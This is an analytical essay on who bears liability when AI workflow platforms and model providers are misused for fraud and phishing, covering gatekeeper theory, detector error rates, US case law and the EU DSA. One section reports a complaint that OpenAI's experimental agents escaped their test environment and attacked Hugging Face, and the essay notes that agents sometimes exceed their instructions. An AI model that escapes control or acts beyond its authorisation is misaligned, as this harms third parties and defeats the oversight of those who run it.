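*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing at a lower cost than the alternatives would. It is difficult to prove that this condition is met.

### The case for making internet providers liable

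*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) came closest to the problem of AI workflows. At the time, American internet service providers were largely immune from liability when their subscribers spread viruses, and Lichtman and Posner wanted to end that immunity.

Lichtman and Posner began with a situation that needs no special rule. If a delivery driver is easy to identify and can pay for any accident, he and his employer can divide the risk in his contract. Virus writers were different because they were hard to trace and could not pay for damage that some estimates put in the billions. Internet providers could have agreed to cover harm caused by each other's subscribers, but Lichtman and Posner thought so many contracts would always be out of date.

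They thought internet providers had enough control to help, because a provider could notice a sudden burst of traffic from a home computer, slow or cut the connection, and keep records that might identify the culprit.

Lichtman and Posner also considered the activity level, which is economists' term for how much of a risky activity a company does. Even a careful company may do too much if other people bear the harm. If n8n had to compensate phishing victims, for example, it might offer fewer free trials, even if it had no better way to detect abuse. Lichtman and Posner doubted that this argument alone justified holding internet providers liable, because new subscribers also benefit online shops, friends and others who pay the provider nothing.

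Much of this reasoning applies to hosted workflow platforms. The swindler is hard to find, the restaurants he cheats have no contract with the platform, and the platform can suspend his account. But Lichtman and Posner did not think control alone justified liability. A telephone company could probably reduce crank calls by watching calling patterns, but doing so would invade its customers' privacy and interfere with many ordinary calls, and crank calls do too little harm to justify that.

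They were less forgiving of a company that arranges not to know what its customers do. They said excusing it would encourage another company to "knowingly and intentionally stick its head in the sand". Zero data retention and self-hosting could both raise suspicion of deliberate ignorance, though a hospital may want either simply to keep patient records confidential.

### Objections to making companies liable

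The most common objection to liability is that it leads to over-blocking. Hamdani argues in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* that an internet provider's incentives differ from its users', so full liability would lead it to censor too much. A platform that earns $5 a month from a security student has little reason to keep the account if a mistake could cost it thousands of dollars. The American digital-rights group CDT (2012) warned that liability risks discourage companies from letting people post material at all. Companies may also turn away clients, a danger that *Beware of the Watchdog* identifies in accounting.

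Lichtman and Posner reply that society doesn't stop inspecting restaurant kitchens because restaurants bring customers to neighbouring shops. If internet access benefits other people, they say, the government should subsidise it and leave the liability in place. This is a good answer to the worry about higher prices, but a weaker one to the worry about wrongful suspensions. Anthropic's terms, for example, exclude liability for losses caused by such suspensions. If the law made Anthropic pay for missed fraud, it would suspend accounts too readily, because its customers would bear most of the cost of wrongful suspensions. Compensating those customers, or at least giving them a quick appeal, would reduce this imbalance.

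Monitoring also reduces privacy. Lichtman and Posner suggest that internet providers could record the size, duration and timing of messages but not their content, and that officials could order a provider to preserve records but would need a court's permission to read them. This could work well against viruses, which often cause unusual traffic, but much less well against fraud, where the traffic can look ordinary.

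Liability could also lead companies to keep fewer records, since a company without records is harder to sue. Lichtman and Posner would make the company prove that it took adequate precautions, or treat the failure to keep records as a fault in itself. Either rule would discourage companies from offering zero retention, even to customers with good reasons to want it.

Large companies can absorb these costs more easily than small ones. A review team that costs $1 million a year costs $1 per customer for a platform with a million customers, and $100 for one with 10,000. Large companies may also use safety rules to keep competitors out. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models this problem in a related setting, where a person lets an AI agent use their account on someone else's platform. If the platform can refuse any agent, it may do so to protect its own business, discouraging investment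 in useful agents. But if the user alone decides, the company behind the agent has too little reason to prevent harm to others.

Zhang and Xu propose certifying agents that meet verifiable standards, such as rate limits and auditable records, and giving them protected access. Their simulations illustrate the argument but do not measure real disputes. A similar certificate could help a small workflow platform prove that it had done enough to prevent misuse, if it could afford the audit. Certification would also limit the discretion of companies that police other companies. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo sees promise in such policing but warns that a poorly designed system would create "unaccountable authority".

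When several companies share a duty, each may do less to fulfill it. Suppose a scan would cost a platform $60,000 and prevent $100,000 of fraud. If the platform expects to pay for the whole loss, it will scan. If it expects to split the loss equally with the model provider, its share is $50,000, so it saves $10,000 by not scanning.

*Multiple Gatekeepers* examines a similar problem in securities fraud, where one firm's ability to deter fraud may depend on what the others do, and proposes reforms that would compel them to cooperate. Lichtman and Posner would let a victim recover the whole loss from any liable internet provider, which could then seek contributions from the rest. That makes suing easier, but the platform in the example still gains by doing nothing if the two companies split the bill equally. Dividing the bill by fault would work better, because a platform that had skipped a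 worthwhile scan would pay most of it. Division by fault also suits cases where victims could have protected themselves, and Lichtman and Posner favour something like it between internet providers and their subscribers.

Companies may already do some work to prevent misuse without being legally required to. In response to Lichtman and Posner, a working paper announced on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2012) documented informal institutions through which internet providers made and enforced their own rules against malware. The exchanges between Meta and OpenAI about scam centres are a more recent example of voluntary cooperation.

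A more basic objection is that courts cannot reliably identify the cheapest cost avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises Rizzo's argument that technological change and the lack of an objective measure of social cost make the search hopeless, and that strict liability is preferable because it is more predictable. AI workflows illustrate his point about change, because the company best placed to prevent misuse can lose that position when a customer moves a workflow to their own server. Even without exact figures, a court can still make rougher comparisons. It can see, for example, that n8n can take down a page on its own domain more cheaply than thousands of recipients can learn to recognise it.

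### How false alarms add to the cost

A detector can seem accurate and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose 500 of a model provider's 1,000,000 accounts are abusive, and its detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. It would flag 450 abusive accounts and 9,995 honest ones, so only about 4% of the flagged accounts would be abusive. Reviewing all the flagged accounts, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,740 hours.

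Now suppose the workflow platform has its own signal, perhaps based on hosted pages and sign-up details. It catches 80% of abusers and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. If the two signals' errors are independent, the companies could combine the signals in two ways.

| When the companies act | Abusers caught | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's signal flags the account | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
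| Both signals flag the account | 360 | About 100 | 78% |
| Either signal flags the account | 490 | About 19,890 | 2% |

Requiring both signals cuts the review to about 77 hours but misses 140 abusers. Acting on either one catches 98% of the abusers but also flags nearly 20,000 honest customers. The better rule depends on what the companies do to the customers they flag. They could reasonably delay a bulk email for an hour after one signal but wait for both before closing an account. To combine the signals, they have to know that the two alerts concern the same person, which they can learn from safety identifiers.

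The results get much worse if both signals tend to flag the same honest customers. For example, a security firm that tests its clients' networks may trigger the provider's signal with its prompts and the platform's with its connectors. If the provider also flags half of the honest accounts that the platform flags, requiring both signals would flag about 5,000 honest customers along with the 360 abusers, and only about 7% of the flags would be right.

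Both signals can also miss the same people. If the 50 abusers the provider misses are all among the 100 the platform misses, acting on either signal catches 450, no more than the provider catches alone. A patient scammer with a registered business and polite prompts might well avoid detection by both. Shared misses are also likely if the platform's filter is the provider's moderation tool. Complaints from recipients would probably be a more useful second signal, because they show whether the offer was true.

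A platform can also make it more likely that a flag is right by screening fewer accounts. Suppose that only 20,000 of the million accounts try to email many strangers, and that 400 of the 500 abusers are among them. If the provider's detector screened only this group, it would catch 360 abusers and wrongly flag 196 honest customers, so about 65% of its flags would be right. This approach would catch as many abusers as the two signals together, with not many more false alarms, and would need only one detector.

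### Four kinds of misuse

When someone asks a model for ransomware, the model provider can usually prevent the misuse at the lowest cost. It already runs classifiers, the request itself is strong evidence of misuse, and a refusal comes before any harm. The case for relying on the provider is weakest on Kraakman's condition that the wrongdoer cannot simply go elsewhere. The operator in Zhuhai whose requests OpenAI refused, for example, relied mainly on DeepSeek. A duty on every large commercial provider would therefore prevent more misuse than a duty on one, though neither would affect someone running an open-weight model at home.

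Recipients' mail services are much better placed than the model provider to stop bulk fraudulent messages. They also have a reason to act because customers who get too much spam may leave. By Kraakman's test, the law may therefore have little to gain from imposing a duty on them. A workflow platform has a weaker incentive because the recipients aren't its customers. Requiring platforms to restrict emails from trial accounts, as Zoho already does, would burden honest businesses little, but it would not cover self-hosted workflows.

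The case for giving the platform a duty to prevent misuse is strongest when it hosts phishing pages on a domain that email filters trust, as n8n did. The platform can easily inspect and remove the page, while the model provider may have no part in the scheme. A phisher can move to another website but may lose the benefit of the trusted address, so removal hinders them more than a model's refusal hinders someone who can switch models. The platform also creates some of the danger by putting strangers' pages on the domain that its business customers use. The main drawback is that legitimate login forms can trigger false alarms.

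Unauthorised scanning has no obvious cheapest cost avoider, because neither the model provider nor the platform normally knows whether the owner of the scanned server agreed to the scan. Asking every customer for the owner's written permission would burden honest security firms, and a criminal could forge it. The company that hosts the scanning machine can at least act on complaints from the targets.

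The server's owner may be able to prevent the worst harm at the lowest cost, by installing a fix the software's maker has already published. Lichtman and Posner make a similar point about pedestrians, who can reduce their risk by crossing the road carefully, though this does not excuse careless drivers. A small charity may have no one to install the fix, so leaving the whole burden with owners would be harsh.

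If the scanner runs on self-hosted tools, a duty on the toolmaker may come too late. The file-sharing company Grokster lost in court, but Zittrain observes in *History of Online Gatekeeping* that the loss had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software. ARTEX may be a similar case, since people were still sharing copies after its developer withdrew it.

### What 1,901 incidents can and cannot show

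For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected records of 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and used Claude models to label them. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human coder's.

The labels include each company's role. As in the EU's AI Act, a deployer is whoever used the AI system under their own authority, and a provider is whoever developed it and put it on the market under their own name. An upstream provider supplied the component that failed or through which the harm happened, such as a language model inside another company's product. Someone who runs a scam for money counts as a deployer, but someone who uses AI to harass an acquaintance does not.

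Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies warn investors about the harm their AI systems cause. In the United States, companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers had filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. In half of these incidents, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk before or after. Providers had disclosed it beforehand in 58% of their incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only deployed the system.

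Companies had not disclosed the risk in 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the harm falls on the victims and rarely on the company, partly because the law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. This fits Kraakman's concern about gatekeepers with too little reason to act. The evidence is indirect, however, because the researchers observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them or what they did to prevent fraud.

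The study provides even less evidence about how to divide responsibility between a model provider and a workflow platform. Its main analysis counted a company only if it had provided or deployed the whole AI system. Adding upstream providers brought in just 53 more incidents and hardly changed the results. But the coders could use only the database entries and the articles linked to them, and a journalist who interviews the victim of a romance scam may have no way of knowing which model wrote the messages or which platform sent them. The small increase therefore doesn't show that model providers seldom contribute to misuse.

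Misuse accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901. This is largely because the records name no responsible company or organisation for 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse cases. The 1,901 also exclude incidents linked to companies that did not file with the commission, including OpenAI and Anthropic, although the researchers linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. News coverage also favours large companies in English-speaking countries, so a small automation company could have a serious fraud problem that never enters the databases.

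The labels also have no obvious place for a mail service that only delivered the messages, even if it could have stopped them at the lowest cost. The databases record harm that happened, not the scams that a filter blocked or the honest customers it suspended by mistake. A regulator would need those figures from the companies to apply Hand's formula to a real platform.

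## Liability under United States law

American courts do not usually hold a company liable just because it could have prevented a fraud cheaply. The victim generally has to prove that the company took part in the fraud or failed in a duty of its own. Even then, a federal law called Section 230 may block the claim.

Suppose a restaurant owner in Fresno, California, receives an email from the swindler's payroll workflow and pays $8,000 for software that does not exist. The workflow runs on n8n's hosted service, an OpenAI model wrote the email, and Gmail delivered it. The owner could try to sue the swindler, n8n, OpenAI or Google.

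### The swindler

The claim against the swindler is the easiest to prove, because he lied to get the owner's money. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the swindler told an agent only to "sell payroll software" and the model invented a list of satisfied customers, he would still be responsible for the list.

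Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or shares the blame with someone else. If the owner sued OpenAI, the company could not argue that its model had acted by itself, but it could argue that the swindler had caused the loss. The law therefore matters more for accidents than for deliberate misuse, where there is nearly always a person to blame.

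Companies may find it hard to dispute that harm caused by an AI agent was foreseeable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that everyone now knows agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so a company cannot call the resulting harm unforeseeable merely because it did not expect that particular action.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took a similar approach to hacking in the summer of 2026. According to Techdirt, a technology law blog, the court ruled that under the federal hacking law a person, not the AI agent, gains access to a computer. Deciding which person can be difficult. If an extortionist's workflow broke into servers it had found through Shodan, the extortionist would be the obvious candidate because he chose the targets.

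The owner may win against the swindler and still collect nothing, whereas the three companies can pay.

### Whose words they were

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's guide to the recent cases, compares the protected company to the owner of a pipe, who is not responsible for the water that other people send through it.

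n8n would be in a strong position if the swindler had written a payment page and n8n had only served it from a webhook. It would probably keep its immunity even if it had ignored complaints. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, maintains that the law protects a decision to leave material up as much as a decision to remove it. He adds that companies that merely carry other people's material get as much protection as those that host it. On that view Google has a good defence for delivering the email.

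Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for its own words, and the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. Text can therefore have more than one provider, and the company that ran the model may be one of them.

A federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, decided two cases on this point on 24 March 2026. Both involved Facebook advertisements for "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which scammers talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the investors said that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated text and images for the advertisements. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' prompts, but still considered the wording Meta's creation.

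In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread scammers' advertisements. Judge Seeborg dismissed the case because the scammers alone had made the false statements and Meta's distribution tools were neutral, in that anyone could use them for honest advertising. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) thinks *Bouck* could mean that Section 230 immunity rarely covers new text from a model.

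OpenAI would therefore have a weaker claim to immunity for the payroll email than n8n would for the payment page. OpenAI could reply that the swindler supplied the lie by telling the model that the software existed, and that the model only phrased it well. This argument is good if the model repeated what it was told, but much weaker if the model added a false claim of its own, such as "3,000 restaurants already trust us". A court might have to compare the prompt with the email to determine which happened, and OpenAI may have deleted the prompt by then.

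n8n's position is less certain if the swindler paid for the model with n8n's prepaid credits, because n8n then supplied the writing as well as the delivery. It could argue that OpenAI's model wrote the email and that n8n just passed it on. Meta had no such argument in *Bouck*, since it ran the writing tool itself.

Other courts have set different limits on Section 230 immunity. Crowell reports that in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a court in the same California district held that a website does not lose its immunity by using AI to moderate content. Under that ruling, n8n could presumably use a model to scan its customers' pages without becoming responsible for them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), however, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous video to a child. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like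 This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) describes a decision by Massachusetts's highest court that severely limited the immunity in that state, or perhaps eliminated it.

*Bouck* is a weak precedent. Seeborg had to assume that the investors' account was true, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that his decision does not bind other courts and that the Ninth Circuit may never endorse it.

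### What a company has to know

Even without immunity, OpenAI would be liable only if the owner had a valid claim, and the claims in *Bouck* later failed. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, lists three claims that Seeborg initially allowed: aiding and abetting fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment. In June he dismissed them all under a statute that bars certain state-law claims about the sale of shares. To get past Section 230, the investors had argued that Meta helped write the false statements. But that argument made the case about Meta's own statements to investors, so the statute applied.

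The restaurant owner would avoid that problem because payroll software is not a share. The owner's main difficulty would be proving that n8n or OpenAI knew enough about the fraud to have aided it.

The leading case on aiding and abetting is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter and other social media companies under an antiterrorism law, saying the companies had hosted and recommended ISIS material and done too little to remove it. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. According to Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023), the Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" and aid to the particular attack that injured the plaintiffs. Twitter had given ISIS no special treatment. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme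 Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court's worry that a looser rule would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of what they sold.

An online service that treats a criminal like every other customer is therefore unlikely to be aiding him, even if it knows in general that some customers are criminals. n8n surely knows that some people use its webhooks for phishing, but under *Taamneh* that knowledge would not make it a participant in the Fresno fraud.

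The US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) set a stricter test for copyright, to which Section 230 does not apply. Over roughly two years, Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices that people were using its connections to share music illegally. It sent warnings and suspended some subscribers, but Sony said Cox cut off only 32 for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox countered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the piracy identified. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion.

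The Supreme Court reversed the finding of liability. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a company contributes to a customer's copyright infringement only if it intends its service to be used that way. The copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the company encouraged the infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it isn't enough. If the same test applied to fraud, n8n would easily avoid liability, since most of its customers automate ordinary office work. The seller of a program like AkiraBot might be liable, because the program includes tools for getting past websites' bot tests.

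Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the test was too narrow. She would also have allowed a claim for aiding and abetting, in which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it can be liable even without wanting the shooting. Cox lacked this kind of knowledge because each notice identified only an internet connection, which a whole household might share or a smaller provider might resell to thousands.

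OpenAI is in much the same position when all of n8n's customers reach it through one account. A safety identifier would give OpenAI more specific knowledge, and so possibly more legal risk if it did nothing. This gives model providers a reason not to ask for identifiers, though being able to block individual users probably matters more to them.

Neither Supreme Court decision directly governs the owner's claim, because fraud is mostly a matter of state law. California's rule may be easier to satisfy. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a state appeals court held that a bank's ordinary transactions for a customer can count as aiding his fraud if the bank actually knows they are helping him commit a specific wrong. Suppose a victim's bank sent n8n proof of the payroll scam, and n8n's staff confirmed it but left the workflow running because the customer paid on time. The Fresno owner, whose email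 went out the following week, would have good evidence that n8n knew about the scam.

It is much less clear whether an automated alert counts as knowledge. In *Bouck*, Meta said that software had reviewed the advertisements, so no employee had seen how suspicious they looked. Seeborg found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman objects that Seeborg never explained when a company knows what its machines have detected. The detector in the earlier example was wrong about most of the accounts it flagged. An alert from it gives a model provider a reason to investigate, but it would be unfair to treat the alert as knowledge of a fraud.

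The owner therefore faces a different problem with each company. n8n may well know who the swindler is, but Section 230 will often protect the company from liability. OpenAI has less protection for text its model generated, but it probably did not know that the text was part of a fraud.

### Carelessness

To prove negligence, the owner would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, but not that it knew about this fraud. However, people and companies in the United States generally have no duty to protect others from criminals unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the criminal. Seeborg did not require one in *Bouck*, because the investors alleged that Meta had actively helped with the advertisements. The owner could argue that OpenAI's model also actively helped with the fraud. California courts are also reluctant to award damages for negligence when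 the victim has lost only money, as the owner has.

A careful company may win even if its model wrote something false. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a man's lawsuit over false statements by ChatGPT, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The court found that a reasonable reader would have known from ChatGPT's warnings not to take the output as fact, and that OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. It did not rely on immunity. OpenAI could cite similar efforts to prevent fraud, but the warnings would not help it in Fresno, because the owner saw only an email from a supposed payroll company.

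Other courts are still considering how far these duties extend. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI and alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI could make both arguments more forcefully about the payroll email, since a sales pitch gives less cause for alarm than questions about a shooting.

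### Rytr and the means of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, a small company whose AI writing service could write customer reviews from a few details. The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive the public. Some customers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and the final order in December 2024 banned it from offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials.

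A year later, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order by a 2-0 vote. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* accepts that supplying the means of deception can be illegal, and describes three situations in which courts and the FTC have found it so:

- The supplier gives a seller deceptive marketing material, which the seller uses on consumers.
- The product is deceptive by nature.
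- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

The FTC decided that the case against Rytr did not fit any of them. The service had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit, and the original complaint did not identify any false review that had been published. The FTC added that, under the same theory, the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones would also be liable.

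The comparison with pencils is not entirely convincing, because a pencil does not write the review. The FTC treated the customer as the author of whatever the model wrote, while a few months later Judge Seeborg treated Meta as an author of the advertisements its model wrote. A regulator and a court could therefore disagree about whether a company that sells AI writing is an author of what its model produces.

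For a workflow platform, the third situation is the most important. "Reason to know" is a lower standard than the intent that the Supreme Court required in *Cox*. If n8n received a bank's detailed report about the payroll firm and kept sending the firm's emails, the FTC could plausibly argue that n8n had reason to know. The Fresno owner could not bring that case, because only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act. The FTC may be reluctant to bring it, since it dropped its order against Rytr as a burden on AI innovation.

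### How phone companies police each other

Telephone law assigns responsibility more directly. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls. Life Corporation passed them to Lingo Telecom, which put them on the public network.

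American phone companies attach digital signatures to calls to vouch for the number the recipient sees. Lingo gave these calls the highest rating, which is meant for callers the company knows and who have a right to use the number, but the number belonged to someone else. In August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) $1 million and to check its customers and other phone companies more carefully. The FCC also fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges the following year.

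Lingo had failed in its own duties, so the FCC did not have to prove that it wanted to deceive voters or even knew what the calls contained. A phone company must know its customers. It must also take reasonable and effective steps to ensure that any company handing it calls (its "upstream provider") is not using it to carry illegal calls in bulk. When investigators trace a suspicious call, each company in the chain generally has 24 hours to say where it got the call. Phone companies must also refuse calls from American carriers that are not listed in an FCC database of companies with plans for preventing illegal calls.

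Similar rules could work for AI workflows. n8n would have to check that the payroll firm was a real business before letting it email thousands of strangers. OpenAI would only have to check that n8n was doing this and answering questions promptly, not investigate the firm itself. If OpenAI traced a fraudulent email to n8n's account, n8n would have a day to identify the customer. Each company would be responsible for its direct customer, which suits a chain that no company can see in full. A company would also find it harder to defend itself by saying it had never heard of the swindler.

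The FCC has applied these ideas to Telnyx, which is quite like a workflow platform because it provides phone services for developers. In February 2025 the FCC proposed fining Telnyx about $4.5 million after customers who had signed up under false identities made calls posing as FCC staff. Telnyx disputed the fine. Its limits on trial accounts were fairly strict by the standards of workflow platforms, but they evidently did not settle whether it knew its customers.

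The telephone rules depend on every call entering the public network through a phone company, so a caller whom one carrier refuses must find another that is willing to break the rules. AI workflows have no equivalent requirement, and the swindler could avoid similar checks by hosting n8n himself and running an open-weight model. The rules also do little for victims directly, since the FCC's penalties go to the government. If the workflow had phoned the Fresno restaurant instead of emailing it, the rules would have applied to the carrier but not to n8n.

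### California's suit and the White House accord

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, concerns the company's own experiments. In July, hundreds of agents running on experimental models got out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. No customer had asked them to, so the suit does not test whether model providers must prevent misuse. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

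California argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI responded that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Even if California wins, the result would not apply well to the payroll scam. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose the models, the test and the safeguards, so it has no swindler to blame and no third-party content for which to claim immunity. AB 316 would also stop it from blaming the agents. In June, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI over the public version of ChatGPT. That case is closer to a customer's use of a model, but it centres on harm to users, including children, and on what OpenAI told them.

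A ruling that OpenAI had to monitor its tests better could still influence what courts expect of its monitoring elsewhere. The company would have a harder time arguing that watching for dangerous activity is impractical if a court had already ordered it to do so.

The federal government has relied more on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord of September 2026. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Google and OpenAI sell workflow tools among many other products, but no independent workflow platform signed. An auditor might therefore examine how OpenAI handles a suspicious prompt from n8n's account without anyone examining how n8n handles the customer who wrote it. The Fresno owner could not sue over a broken promise in the accord, though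 a lawyer might cite the accord as evidence of what a careful company does.

### Should the immunity be wider?

People who favour strong immunity worry mostly about the cost of lawsuits, including those the company would win. That cost rose in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal if a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the digital-rights group EFF, argues that platforms will now have to fight long and expensive cases before getting them dismissed. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) similarly complains that the court reduced an immunity from being sued to a defence against liability.

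If 300 restaurants each lost $8,000 to the payroll scam, their combined claim of $2.4 million might attract a class-action lawyer. A small platform might settle a weak case because it could not afford to keep fighting, then protect itself by closing the accounts of any customers who looked risky. Section 230 also protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith, so weakening it could make them more hesitant to act against scammers.

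The case against extending the immunity to AI-written text rests on authorship. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that a model which invents a false statement cannot be passing on someone else's information. AI companies may answer that the model only remixes its training data, but courts hold people responsible for what they write even though people also build sentences from words they have met before. Immunity would be especially harsh when the user did not ask for the false statement, because the victim might then have nobody to sue.

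Some members of Congress have wanted to settle the question by statute. Fortune (2025) describes a bill from Senator Josh Hawley to make clear that AI companies are not immune from liability for what their systems generate. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it with an objection.

The argument about authorship seems stronger, partly because OpenAI does not need immunity to be safe from most claims over fraud. A victim would still have to prove that the company knew about the fraud or was careless, and neither is true of a model provider that received an ordinary request for a sales email. Letting judges dismiss weak claims early, or allowing quick appeals, addresses the worry about expensive lawsuits better than protecting a company that knowingly helped a fraud.

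The existing immunity for hosts is hardest to defend when a platform has received clear proof of a scam and done nothing. Congress could make the immunity conditional, as European law does, so that n8n would lose it for a phishing page it had confirmed and left online. Congress did something similar in copyright law, which gives internet providers a "safe harbour" from liability for their customers' piracy if they cut off repeat offenders. But Sotomayor pointed out that after *Cox* these providers face hardly any liability, so they have little reason to meet the condition. A safe harbour for workflow platforms that check their customers would have the same weakness unless platforms that did not check could be held liable.

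## Duties under European and Chinese law

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that stores its customers' material is immune from liability for it only if the company does not know the material is illegal, or acts quickly once it finds out. The rule covers any company that offers such a service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Congress could make American law work the same way.

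### How the hosting exemption works

The DSA protects three kinds of service. A "mere conduit" carries customers' information over a network, and a caching service keeps temporary copies to speed that up. A hosting service stores information that customers provide, at their request. (The DSA's term for the customer is "recipient of the service", which does not mean the person who receives a workflow's emails.)

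n8n stored the fake OneDrive page at a customer's request, so this was almost certainly hosting. If nobody had told n8n about the page and its staff had not found it themselves, the exemption would have protected the company. General awareness that some customers use webhooks for phishing does not count as knowledge of a particular page.

A report can create that knowledge if it is precise and well supported enough for a careful company to recognise the problem. A report with the page's exact address, a screenshot and an explanation that the page does not belong to Microsoft would probably be enough, but an email saying only that "there is phishing on n8n" would not. Once n8n knew about the page, it would have to remove it or block access to it "expeditiously". The DSA does not set a limit in hours, which is a problem with phishing because many victims may click on the first morning.

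When a victim claims compensation, n8n also loses the exemption if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Suppose an n8n employee noticed a new account with Microsoft's logo on its page and 800 visitors in one morning, and did nothing. A court might well decide that these facts made the illegality apparent.

If n8n loses the exemption, the victim still needs a valid claim under national law, such as negligence, to hold it liable. Nothing like Section 230 would block that claim.

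### Checks the law allows but does not require

EU countries cannot impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. A court can still order n8n to take down a specific page. An authority empowered by national law can also order n8n to identify a customer, but only from information n8n already collected to provide its service. If n8n asked only for an email address at sign-up, the police may get nothing more.

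n8n can scan pages voluntarily. Under Article 7, a company does not lose its exemption merely because it looks for illegal material in good faith and with care. Care includes choosing tools that make few mistakes. The detector in the earlier example, which was wrong about 96% of the accounts it flagged, would be a poor basis for closing accounts automatically but a reasonable way to select accounts for staff to review.

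The DSA removes one reason not to scan, but scanning still carries some legal risk. A company can obtain knowledge through its own investigations, so if n8n's staff confirm that a page is phishing, the company has to act. A company that never looks can keep its exemption. It is also unclear whether an alert that no employee has read counts as knowledge, the same question that troubled the American court in the Meta case.

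A host generally has to give reasons when it suspends a customer for illegal content or a breach of its terms. Those reasons would help an honest payroll firm, since neither n8n's nor Zapier's policy describes a way to appeal. The duty does not apply to deceptive commercial material sent in bulk, such as spam.

The DSA also contains an idea close to that of the cheapest cost avoider. Requests to act against illegal material should generally go to the company with the technical and operational ability to act against that specific item, so that legal material stays available. For the OneDrive page, that company is n8n, because the business that rents servers to n8n might have to shut down many honest customers' workflows to remove one page.

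### Messages and model output

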